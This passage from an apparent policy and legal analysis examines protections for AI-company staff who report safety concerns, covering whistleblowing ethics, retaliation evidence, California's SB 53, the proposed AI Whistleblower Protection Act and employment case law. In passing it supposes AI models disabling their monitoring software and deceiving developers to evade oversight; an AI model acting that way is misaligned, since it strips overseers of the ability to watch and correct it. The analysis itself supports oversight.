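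Michael Davis thought that De George's theory failed to fit well-known cases, such as that of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His testimony could not save the crew, who were already dead. Davis argued in 1996 that the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. In his view, an employee has a duty to reveal what she has learned through her work if she justifiably believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread such cases.

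The complicity theory is particularly relevant to safety researchers because their work often reassures other people. If a researcher helped write an evaluation that rated a model safe to release, and later finds log entries that contradict it, the evaluation will keep misleading readers until someone corrects it. Removing her from the project would stop her from contributing further, which an engineer who merely objected to building the model might welcome. But it would leave the evaluation uncorrected and might take away her means of correcting it. On Davis's view, she would then have more reason to speak, possibly outside the company.

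Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat whistleblowing as a duty of office. People who hold roles in an organisation have powers for particular purposes and owe one another an account of how they use them. Reporting a colleague's misuse of those powers is therefore part of the job, and an employer who punishes someone for reporting it is punishing her for doing her work. This argument fits a safety researcher well, since her company hired her to find failures and gave her access to the logs for that purpose.

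But a duty of office also applies to the discloser. She has to account for how she used her own access, and reporting a danger doesn't excuse her from explaining why she copied 3,000 files. The theory also suits public institutions, where law largely fixes what an office is for, better than a private company that can redefine a researcher's role. A company could move her to other work and say that her new office doesn't require the logs.

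The three theories support two duties for employers, but none gives an employee a right to keep reading model weights. An employer that wants staff to report internally first has to make internal reporting safe, and an employer that takes the evidence away from a discloser has to ensure that someone independent of the accused managers can still examine it.

### What reporting costs employees and companies

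People who expose wrongdoing at work often suffer for it, although the best-known figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The researchers drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, discarded those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Someone other than the company did so in 152 cases, and in 26 of these it was an employee. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, they had quit under duress, or their responsibilities had changed significantly.

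The 82% appears to come from 14 of only 17 cases, and one executive accounts for more than one of them. The 14 also include a chief executive who resigned after forcing his company to reveal its problems and found a similar post within a year, and a HealthSouth vice president who was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Neither case is much like that of a researcher whose manager has locked her account. Dyck and colleagues say they often could not tell whether an employee's disclosure led to her job loss or resulted from it. They also did not compare these employees with colleagues at the same companies who had stayed silent, some of whom presumably also lost their jobs once the fraud came out.

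So the study can't show how much a disclosure raises the chance of losing a job, but it is better evidence that employees expect to suffer for disclosing. In 37% of the employee cases, the employee hid their identity, although exposing a large fraud might have made them famous. Journalists who exposed frauds put their names on the story in about three-quarters of cases.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and large rewards are more likely in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees there exposed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or staff brought to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of larger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. A researcher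 who writes to her board about an incident log has no such reward to offset losing access, so even a mild restriction may deter her.

#### What companies gain from hearing complaints

Companies that receive more internal reports seem to have fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and less costly material lawsuits. Stubben and Welch (2020) found this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, an analysis of nearly two million reports to over 1,000 listed US companies, using records from the hotline operator NAVEX Global.

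The two researchers give figures for this in a summary of an earlier version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much companies differ) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They found no evidence that heavier hotline use went with more reports to regulators, which should reassure managers who fear that inviting complaints will encourage staff to take them outside the company.

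It is unclear whether more internal reporting leads to fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were also more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed, so good management may explain both. Most of the reports were also unlike a warning about a dangerous model. Of these reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and 8.1% workplace safety. The study did not track what happened to the people who made them. It gives a company some reason to want internal reports, but doesn't measure how many fewer it would receive if it restricted a discloser's access.

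#### Fear among AI company staff

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an independent nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns staff might raise, what would stop them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they know of. No results appear to be public yet. One limitation is that respondents choose whether to take part and need not name their employer. AIWI plans to screen out impostors partly with questions that probably only lab employees can answer.

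The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys that indicate a fear of retaliation. To rely on such surveys, a company would need to know who answered, how many declined, and whether the questions distinguished dismissal from milder retaliation.

*Call on AI Companies*, which urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Losing a permission, or finding that exports no longer work, is an example of a subtle consequence. If this fear is common, staff may notice even small restrictions, and may read retaliation into changes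 that have nothing to do with them. But these remarks come from people who agreed to talk to a campaigning organisation, and nobody can estimate from them how common the fear is.

AIWI has also collected the accounts of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and large technology companies. AIWI says that one insider's safety reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. The collection shows that some people speak up despite the consequences, but it cannot include those who decided not to.

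A chilling effect is hard to measure for the same reason. Hotline records don't include concerns that nobody raises, and a fall in reports after a dismissal could mean either that staff are frightened or that the company has fixed the problem. The dismissed OpenAI researchers warned that their former colleagues were afraid, but we can't tell from this how many have stopped speaking up. Staff do seem to have plenty of concerns they could raise. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes someone who co-wrote a government-commissioned report as saying that the level of concern was difficult to overstate. A company could learn more by surveying its own safety staff before and after a visible restriction, with someone outside management holding the answers.

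The general finding from other industries that named employees expect to suffer for speaking out probably applies to AI labs, because it depends on ordinary features of employment, such as a manager's control over someone's work. The size of the effect probably differs. Many fraud whistleblowers struggled to find another job, while a well-known AI researcher may have several offers, though she may also forfeit shares worth far more than an accountant's salary. Fraud whistleblowers also reported conduct that was already illegal. A safety researcher is often reporting that something might happen, so she may never be able to prove her concern even if she was right to raise it.

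### A standstill after a disclosure

If fear silences staff and a company's motives are hard to prove, a simple rule has advantages. Under a standstill of, say, ninety days, the company could not reduce a discloser's access at all. She would know before she wrote to the board that her access was protected for that period. Nobody would need to establish her manager's motive for restricting it, which is usually the hardest fact to prove and one on which the company holds nearly all the evidence. The rule would also keep her access to the log while the board looked into her complaint, and it would prevent managers from acting in the days when they are angriest.

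LawAI argues that whistleblowers need protection because employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government hears of it, and fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. That argument supports a ban on retaliation, but a standstill also forbids restrictions unrelated to the disclosure. Its defenders have to show that the additional protection outweighs its drawbacks.

A strict standstill on access restrictions after a disclosure could do enormous harm. Suppose a researcher writes to the board about a safety concern on Monday, and on Wednesday the security team sees her account sending the model weights to a server abroad. The team could not cut off her access. No company would agree to such a rule, and no sensible regulator would impose it. An exception for evidence of theft would address this case, but people would then argue about what counts as evidence, and the rule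 would lose most of the certainty that made it attractive.

Employees could also use a standstill tactically. Stubben and Welch mention the concern that underperforming staff who expect dismissal might file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a leak inquiry is about to reach her would have an even better reason to file one, because a few paragraphs about safety would let her keep her access for three months. Most disclosers would never do this, but a lab with a standstill would have to plan for those who did. It might respond by giving everyone less access from the start, which would harm its own safety research.

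The protection also expires for honest disclosers, so a manager could wait until day 91 to restrict their access. Aschenbrenner lost his job several months after his memo reached OpenAI board members, so a ninety-day rule might well not have helped him. A much longer period would prevent the company from routinely removing old permissions when the discloser changed projects.

It is also unclear whether a formal promise makes people much more willing to speak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed US companies new protection when they reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had an effect. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 frauds that ended before the law and 5 of the 38 that ended after it. These numbers are too small to show that the protection failed, particularly as the sample stops in 2004, but they are a reason not to assume that staff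 will believe a rule because it is written down.

A narrower standstill, which wouldn't suspend every restriction after a disclosure, is easier to defend. The company could promise not to reduce a discloser's access for a fixed period unless it has evidence of a security risk apart from the disclosure. The security team could still stop a theft, but the company would have to decide whether it would have restricted the employee's access without the disclosure.

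### The same treatment for the same conduct

Under the third approach, the company only asks how it would treat another employee who had done the same things with the same access. If it would suspend anyone who copied the weights to a private drive, it may suspend the researcher. If it routinely lets staff export log entries to prepare a board paper, it cannot object when she does. The disclosure neither counts against her nor protects her. A company can explain this rule to its staff in a sentence and check a decision against its past practice.

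The comparison works best where software makes the first decision, as Google said it did with Mitchell's account. Human decisions are harder to compare, because perhaps only a few people at a lab have had similar access, and none of them may have done what the discloser did. The company then has to imagine how it would have treated someone else, and managers who are annoyed with the discloser may sincerely believe they would have been just as strict.

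A more serious problem is that a company can treat all the violations it finds equally but look harder for them among some employees than others. Imagine a lab with 100 researchers, 40 of whom have discussed work on an unapproved messaging app during the past year. Five researchers make safety disclosures. The company searches those five researchers' phones, finds such messages on two, and suspends both owners. It would have suspended anyone else it caught, so it has kept to the rule. But it hasn't searched the other 95 researchers' phones, where it would have found 38 more people who had broken the policy. The disclosers broke the policy at the same rate as their colleagues, but only disclosers were suspended.

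OpenAI has not published how investigators in its leak inquiry chose whose phones to inspect. The search appears fair if they selected people for having seen the leaked design, but if they selected known critics, the later findings would be tainted even if they were all true.

The approach is sound only if the company applies the same comparison to the search. It should be able to say why it examined this person's logs or phone, and whether the same reason would have led it to examine a colleague who had not complained. A leak inquiry might begin with everyone who opened the leaked document. Even that list will include a disproportionate number of safety researchers, so the company also needs to ask whether a person's job explains what she read.

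Checking the complaint will expose some of the discloser's activity. To find out whether she is right about the log, an investigator has to open the entries she cites, and the system may show when she read and exported them. A company can't unlearn this, and it shouldn't ignore clear signs of theft it comes across. But it can avoid turning the check into a general search of her account, which it would not have done to anyone else.

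With that addition, equal treatment is more defensible than either alternative. It allows the company to stop a thief who has also reported a danger, which a strict standstill does not. It also keeps the company from treating criticism as evidence of disloyalty, which a precautionary policy encourages. The reasonable part of the precautionary argument still holds, since a company worried about departing staff can restrict everyone who resigns or gives similar signs of leaving.

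Comparing the researcher with a colleague is less helpful when the disclosure and the suspect conduct are the same act. If she emails the incident log to a regulator, the nearest comparison is a colleague who emailed it to an outsider for no good reason, and the company would certainly restrict his access. Treating the two alike would ignore her purpose in sending it, which De George, Davis, and Ceva and Bocchiola all regard as important. Whether the company may restrict her access depends first on whether the law protects disclosing that material to that recipient.

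## Deciding whether the law protects the disclosure

A whistleblower law protects a disclosure only if it meets that law's conditions on who made it, what it is about, who received it and what grounds the person had for believing it. A company can usually check the first three from the disclosure itself and the person's employment contract. Judging whether she had reasonable grounds takes longer, so it makes sense to do that last. The laws differ on all four points, so if the disclosure fails one law's conditions, the company has to check the next. Restricting her access is legally retaliation only if the employer does it because of a protected disclosure.

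The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Federal protections for other workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud, and most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. Often, none of these laws protects a warning that a legal product may be dangerous.

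### California

California has two relevant laws. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees in all industries who report a violation of the law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and also protects some employees who report a danger that may not be illegal. A company that checks only SB 53's rules on dangers may wrongly conclude that a discloser has no protection.

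#### Who is covered

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably out of date. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone as $16.96 billion, so only the computing threshold could keep Anthropic from counting as a large frontier developer.

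Within these companies, only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The California Labor Code's section 1107 defines this as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
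- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees the law covers. As LawAI notes, a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of weights. A narrow reading would include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A researcher who tests new models for dangerous abilities is probably covered on either reading, but a product engineer who happens to see an incident log may not be. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

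Section 1102.5 covers every employee whose contract is under California law, whatever their job. Neither law covers contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, unless a court decides that a long-term, full-time contractor is really an employee. LawAI says that firms that evaluate models have no protection either, even if they help a government investigation. So if a developer withdraws an outside assessor's access after an unwelcome report, the assessor has to rely on its contract.

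#### What the disclosure is about

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

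This definition excludes many harms that a safety researcher might reasonably worry about. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large it is. Hundreds of separate deaths don't count either, because they don't arise from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, harm to children from a chatbot would not ordinarily be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

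The threshold is also hard to apply to harm that has not yet happened. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. A cyberattack without human oversight is on SB 53's list, but the employee would also have needed reason to think that one such attack could injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. That is hard to show when the likely target is one company's servers. The law sets no minimum probability, so an employee who sees a one-in-500 chance of disaster can't tell whether the risk is "material". LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

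Reporting a violation of the law avoids most of these difficulties. SB 53 itself imposes duties on AI companies. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how it manages them. All frontier developers must publish a report before they release a new model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because these duties are law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them, whether or not she can show that anyone might die.

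A researcher who says her managers ignored their published framework is reporting a breach of SB 53, which section 1102.5 covers. Commentators sometimes overlook this. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion article by two whistleblower lawyers, states that SB 53 protects only people who report catastrophic risk, and Sayidali and colleagues describe it in much the same way. Their description is correct for dangers that break no law.

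Whether the company broke the law therefore depends largely on where the promise was made. If the promise is in the framework that SB 53 requires, breaking it is illegal. If an executive made it in a blog post or at a staff meeting, breaking it may be legal, unless the promise was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Before a company decides that a complaint concerns only an internal disagreement, its lawyers should compare the complaint with the framework line by line.

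#### Who received it

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 has a similar list but includes any government or law enforcement agency. It therefore protects an employee who reports a violation to the Office of Emergency Services, while SB 53 does not protect her for reporting a catastrophic risk there. SB 53 also requires developers to run an internal reporting channel.

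Neither law names a board of directors, but a board has authority over the whole company, so a letter from the researcher to the board probably counts as a report to someone with authority over her. A member of Congress is a harder case, and LawAI doubts that the undefined term "federal authority" includes one. Section 1102.5 also protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, so it may matter whether the employee answered a committee's inquiry or approached a politician on her own initiative.

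Neither law expressly protects a disclosure to the press, the public or a private organisation such as METR. Bloomberg Government suggests that SB 53 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from speaking publicly. The text on FindLaw is narrower. It forbids rules and contracts that prevent a covered employee from giving information to the recipients the law lists, so a company may still be able to forbid her to give the same information to a newspaper.

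Section 1102.5 can also apply before anyone has reported anything. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee because it believes she has disclosed, or may disclose, information to a protected recipient. The rule covers a manager who cuts off a researcher's access to the incident log because he expects her to call the attorney general, even if she never calls. It probably does not cover him if he expects her to call a reporter.

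#### What she reasonably believed

Both California laws require "reasonable cause to believe" what the employee reports, so she can be wrong and still be protected. The company should consider what she could see and what someone with her training might conclude from it, rather than what a later investigation found. For example, a log entry that seemed to show a model disabling its monitor may turn out to record a software fault. If she had no way of knowing about the fault, her mistake was probably reasonable.

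Legal protection depends on the employee's grounds for the disclosure, and a poor relationship with her manager doesn't weaken them. A vague complaint about safety, however sincere, is protected only if she can point to something that would make a reasonable person suspect a violation or a danger.

A researcher can more easily have reasonable cause to believe that a company broke a rule than that it created a catastrophic risk. To judge whether the company broke a rule, she can compare a model's release date with a promise to test the model beforehand. To judge the risk, she has to estimate how many people the model might hurt, perhaps without seeing how the company plans to deploy it.

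### New York, Illinois and a possible federal override

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in that it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, not only reports of illegal conduct. LawAI says that significant harm to even one person can qualify as such a danger. An engineer in a New York office who reported that a chatbot had encouraged a user to hurt himself might therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacked.

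New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI safety laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Employees may be protected even without a whistleblower clause in either act. If a state's general law protects reports of illegal conduct, it should protect a report that a company has broken a safety duty, as section 1102.5 does for SB 53. A company with staff in either state should check which duties already apply to it and whether the act adds protections for employees.

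Congress may override these state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would replace the frontier safety laws of all three states with federal rules. This could affect whistleblowers even if it left section 1102.5 alone. If California's duty to follow a published framework disappeared, an employee who reported that her company had ignored its framework would no longer be reporting a violation of state law. Her report would have to rest on a federal duty instead. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it to override only less strict state laws.

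### Safety claims made to investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, may also protect employees of companies listed on a stock exchange. It has no provisions specific to AI, but according to Bloomberg Government, it may apply when an employee's disclosure concerns securities fraud, fraud against shareholders or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

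A safety problem can fall under this law if the company has misled investors about it. Suppose a company states in its prospectus that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and a researcher finds that it skipped the tests for its best-selling model. When she tells her manager, she is reporting a danger and may also be reporting that the company made a false statement to shareholders. Whether she is protected depends on what she reasonably believed about that statement, so the number of people the model could hurt matters only as a reason for investors to care.

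The misleading statement has to be important enough to affect investors' decisions. At a company worth over a trillion dollars, a statement about one late test might not be, but a statement hiding an incident that could force the company to withdraw its main product probably would be. A researcher also has a stronger case if she identifies the statement that misled investors. If her letter discusses only the danger, the company can argue that the letter had nothing to do with shareholders.

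The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report violations of securities law to the SEC, which can also pay them rewards. An employee who writes only to the board doesn't qualify for the Act's protection. The Act can apply to private companies, because they also raise money from investors and must not defraud them.

#### What a stock-market listing changes for staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its staff can now rely on Sarbanes-Oxley if they report that the company has misled shareholders. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta have been able to do so for years, and those of SpaceX, which also develops AI models, since it listed in June.

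OpenAI has not gone public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Altman as calling September an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in the meantime. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the company is misleading those investors about safety would therefore be better protected by law if they wrote to the SEC than if they wrote only to the board, even though the company would like to hear about problems first.

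A listing also changes what employees can lose. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If an employee's disclosure lowers the share price during that period, her colleagues will lose money and may know whom to blame. Public shareholders are unlikely to help her much, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

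Incident logs also become more sensitive once a company is listed, because they may contain information that would move the share price. Employees who know such information generally aren't allowed to trade on it. A listed company therefore has an ordinary reason to let fewer people read the logs, but that reason applies to everyone who doesn't need them for work.

### Employees who act together

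The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on labour relations in private companies, protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. It would probably protect five researchers who jointly ask their company to stop disciplining staff for speaking to approved assessors, since they are asking about their own treatment. It probably would not protect a researcher who writes to the board alone and on her own behalf.

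It is less certain that the Act protects joint warnings about danger to the public. The employees who signed the July letter calling for slower development clearly acted together, but the letter was mostly about the future of the technology rather than their own jobs. A group that wants the Act's protection would be wise to explain how the problem affects its members' work.

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to direct, discipline or reward other employees on the company's behalf. This could exclude many senior researchers, who often have the most access. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is a supervisor. A "research lead" who sets a project's technical direction but manages nobody may still be an employee. Assigning work to a team of six may make someone a supervisor even if their title is modest.

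### Employees in Europe

Protection for the same disclosure can differ outside the United States. EU member states implement the EU Whistleblower Directive through their own statutes. Since August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An employee in Paris who reports that her company withheld required information about a model may therefore be protected, but she still has to connect her concern to a breach.

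LawAI notes that the directive, unlike California's law, also covers family members. This matters to AI companies because both members of a couple often work in the industry. If an employee makes a disclosure and the developer then restricts the access of her husband, who also works there, the developer could face a claim in Europe that would be harder to bring in California.

British rules on public interest disclosures, which apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London, cover a wider range of subjects. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes danger to someone's health or safety, so she does not have to show that the company broke a law or that more than 50 people are at risk. EU and British rules can both protect a disclosure to the press, but under much stricter conditions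 than a report to the employer.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would create the first federal whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers, but it is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

#### What the bill would cover

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum for computing power or revenue and doesn't require the person's job to concern safety, so a contractor who tests models for a month would have the same protection as the head of a safety team.

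One of the two subjects the bill covers is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's weak security reported almost exactly this kind of lapse. A warning about the security of a model that competitors overtook two years ago might not count.

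The other subject is an "AI violation". This includes any violation of federal law connected with AI. It also includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Sayidali and colleagues say that federal law has protected government employees under the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The standard is easier to meet than SB 53's threshold, but it would still exclude general pessimism. For example, Balesni's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone describes a danger that is substantial but not specific. A log showing that a particular model disabled its monitor three times is far more specific, though someone would still have to explain what harm could follow.

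The bill's text refers to the company's failure to respond to such a danger, which is narrower than its supporters' usual claim that it protects people who report the dangers themselves. An employee who discovers a danger on Monday and tells her manager that afternoon may not yet have a failure to report. If the company suspends her access on Tuesday, it could argue that she had reported only a danger, which it was about to deal with. Courts might reject this argument, since it would leave the most prompt and loyal employees with the least protection. Congress could prevent this argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

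#### Who could receive a report

The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, any member of Congress or a congressional committee. It would also protect her if she reports inside the company to a supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate the misconduct or act on it, which would almost certainly include the board. People who testify in an official investigation or help with one would be protected too. In every case, she would only need to reasonably believe that she was reporting a vulnerability or violation.

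The bill does not mention the press, the public or private assessors. It would therefore have done little to protect Korbak's contacts with METR, unless they were part of an official investigation. It also protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke the law to obtain documents might lose protection even if her report was accurate.

#### What an employee could win

A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. The burden of proof rules would come from an existing law for airline workers.

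If she won, the employer would have to reinstate her with the seniority she would have had, pay twice her lost wages, with interest, and compensate her for other harm, including her legal costs. The department or court could also order any other appropriate remedy. This last provision might matter most to a researcher who still has her job but has lost access to her models. She has no lost wages to double, but an order to restore her permissions would solve her problem.

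Under S. 1792, no contract could take away these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first. Bloomberg Government interprets this as overriding non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. That is probably true when an employee writes to a regulator, but an agreement not to criticise the company in public could survive, since the bill does not protect public criticism. Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 open letter, risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign such an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues say the company backed down after press coverage. Under the bill, he could safely have warned Congress, but might still have had to choose between the money and warning the public.

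#### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so sponsors often attach proposals that might never get their own vote. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors to the people protected, but S. 1792 already covered them when Grassley introduced it.

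Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley asked the Senate in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still negotiating what to include in the defence bill. If they leave out the whistleblower amendment and Congress does not pass S. 1792 separately, S. 1792 will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It has a reasonable chance of returning, because Democrats will control both chambers and three of its six original sponsors are Democrats. A company deciding about someone's access in December 2026 can't treat S. 1792 as binding, but it could adopt the same standard in its own policy.

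### One letter under each law

Suppose the researcher who wrote to her board works in San Francisco, testing models for dangerous abilities at a large frontier developer. She wrote that, according to the incident log, a new model switched off its monitoring software on three dates during ordinary use. The company promises a safety review after any such event in its published framework, but her managers released the model without one. The company states in a document for investors that it follows the framework. She quoted the log entries in her letter but copied no files.

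Her strongest protection is probably section 1102.5, because she is reporting that the company broke its framework and can prove it by comparing two documents. SB 53's rules on dangers may also protect her, but she would have to explain how a model that disables its monitor could cause harm on the required scale. If the company cannot settle these questions quickly, it should assume that the law protects her. It loses little, because it can still restrict her access for an independent security reason, meaning evidence of a risk that would justify the restriction even if she had not made the report.

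The table gives the likely result for her letter to the board, and for the same letter if she had sent it only to the SEC, or only to METR or a newspaper.

| Law | Board | SEC | METR or a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, reports of danger | Likely, if she had reason to expect harm above the threshold | Likely, on the same condition | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Likely | Likely | No |
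| New York's general law, if she worked there | Likely | Likely | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, if the company is listed | Likely, if the false statement mattered to investors | Likely, on the same condition | No |
| Dodd-Frank, listed or not | No | Likely, if she reported that investors were misled | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | No, because she acted alone | No | No |
| EU directive, if she worked in the EU | Likely, if the AI Act required the review | Unlikely, as the SEC is not an EU authority | Only on strict conditions |
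| British rules, if she worked in the UK | Likely | Only on strict conditions | Only on strict conditions |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Likely | Likely | No |

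## Deciding whether an access restriction is unlawful retaliation

A restriction is unlawful retaliation only if the employee's protected disclosure helped to cause it and it harmed her enough to meet the legal threshold. An account lock that seriously harms her isn't retaliation if it had nothing to do with her disclosure, and removing a trivial permission is probably lawful even if a manager does it out of spite. Under the main US whistleblower laws, the employee has to prove both harm and causation. Once she has shown that the disclosure played some part, the employer has to prove, to a high standard, that it would have restricted her access anyway.

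### Whether losing access is serious enough

The leading US test of harm comes from the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Burlington N. & S. F. R. Co. v. White*. White drove a forklift for a railway and sued it under Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination. The railway had moved her from the forklift to ordinary track labour and suspended her without pay for 37 days before reinstating her with back pay. A jury found that both actions were retaliation. On appeal, the railway disputed only whether it had harmed her enough to count as retaliation, and did not contest its motive.

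The judges held that an employee must show that a reasonable employee would have found the action "materially adverse", meaning that it might well have "dissuaded a reasonable worker" from complaining or supporting a complaint. The word "materially" excludes snubs and bad manners. The judges referred to a reasonable worker so that courts would not have to assess one person's unusual feelings. They kept the test general because the same act can be trivial for one person and serious for another. Not inviting an employee to lunch is normally lawful, but excluding the employee from a weekly training lunch that helps people advance may not be.

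An AI company would probably repeat two of the railway's arguments. One was that changing White's tasks could not be retaliation, because her old and new tasks fell within the same job description. The Supreme Court disagreed, because nearly every job includes better and worse duties. Track labour was dirtier and harder, while driving the forklift required more qualifications and carried more prestige. A company that removes a researcher's access to model weights can likewise say that she has kept her title and salary. But if she now spends her days tidying documentation while her colleagues test the new model, her position is much like White's.

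The railway also argued that it would defy reason to treat the suspension as unlawful, because it had imposed the suspension for an investigation, later withdrawn it and repaid the lost wages. The court rejected this argument. A company therefore can't assume that restoring an employee's access after a month cancels the harm.

#### Paid leave

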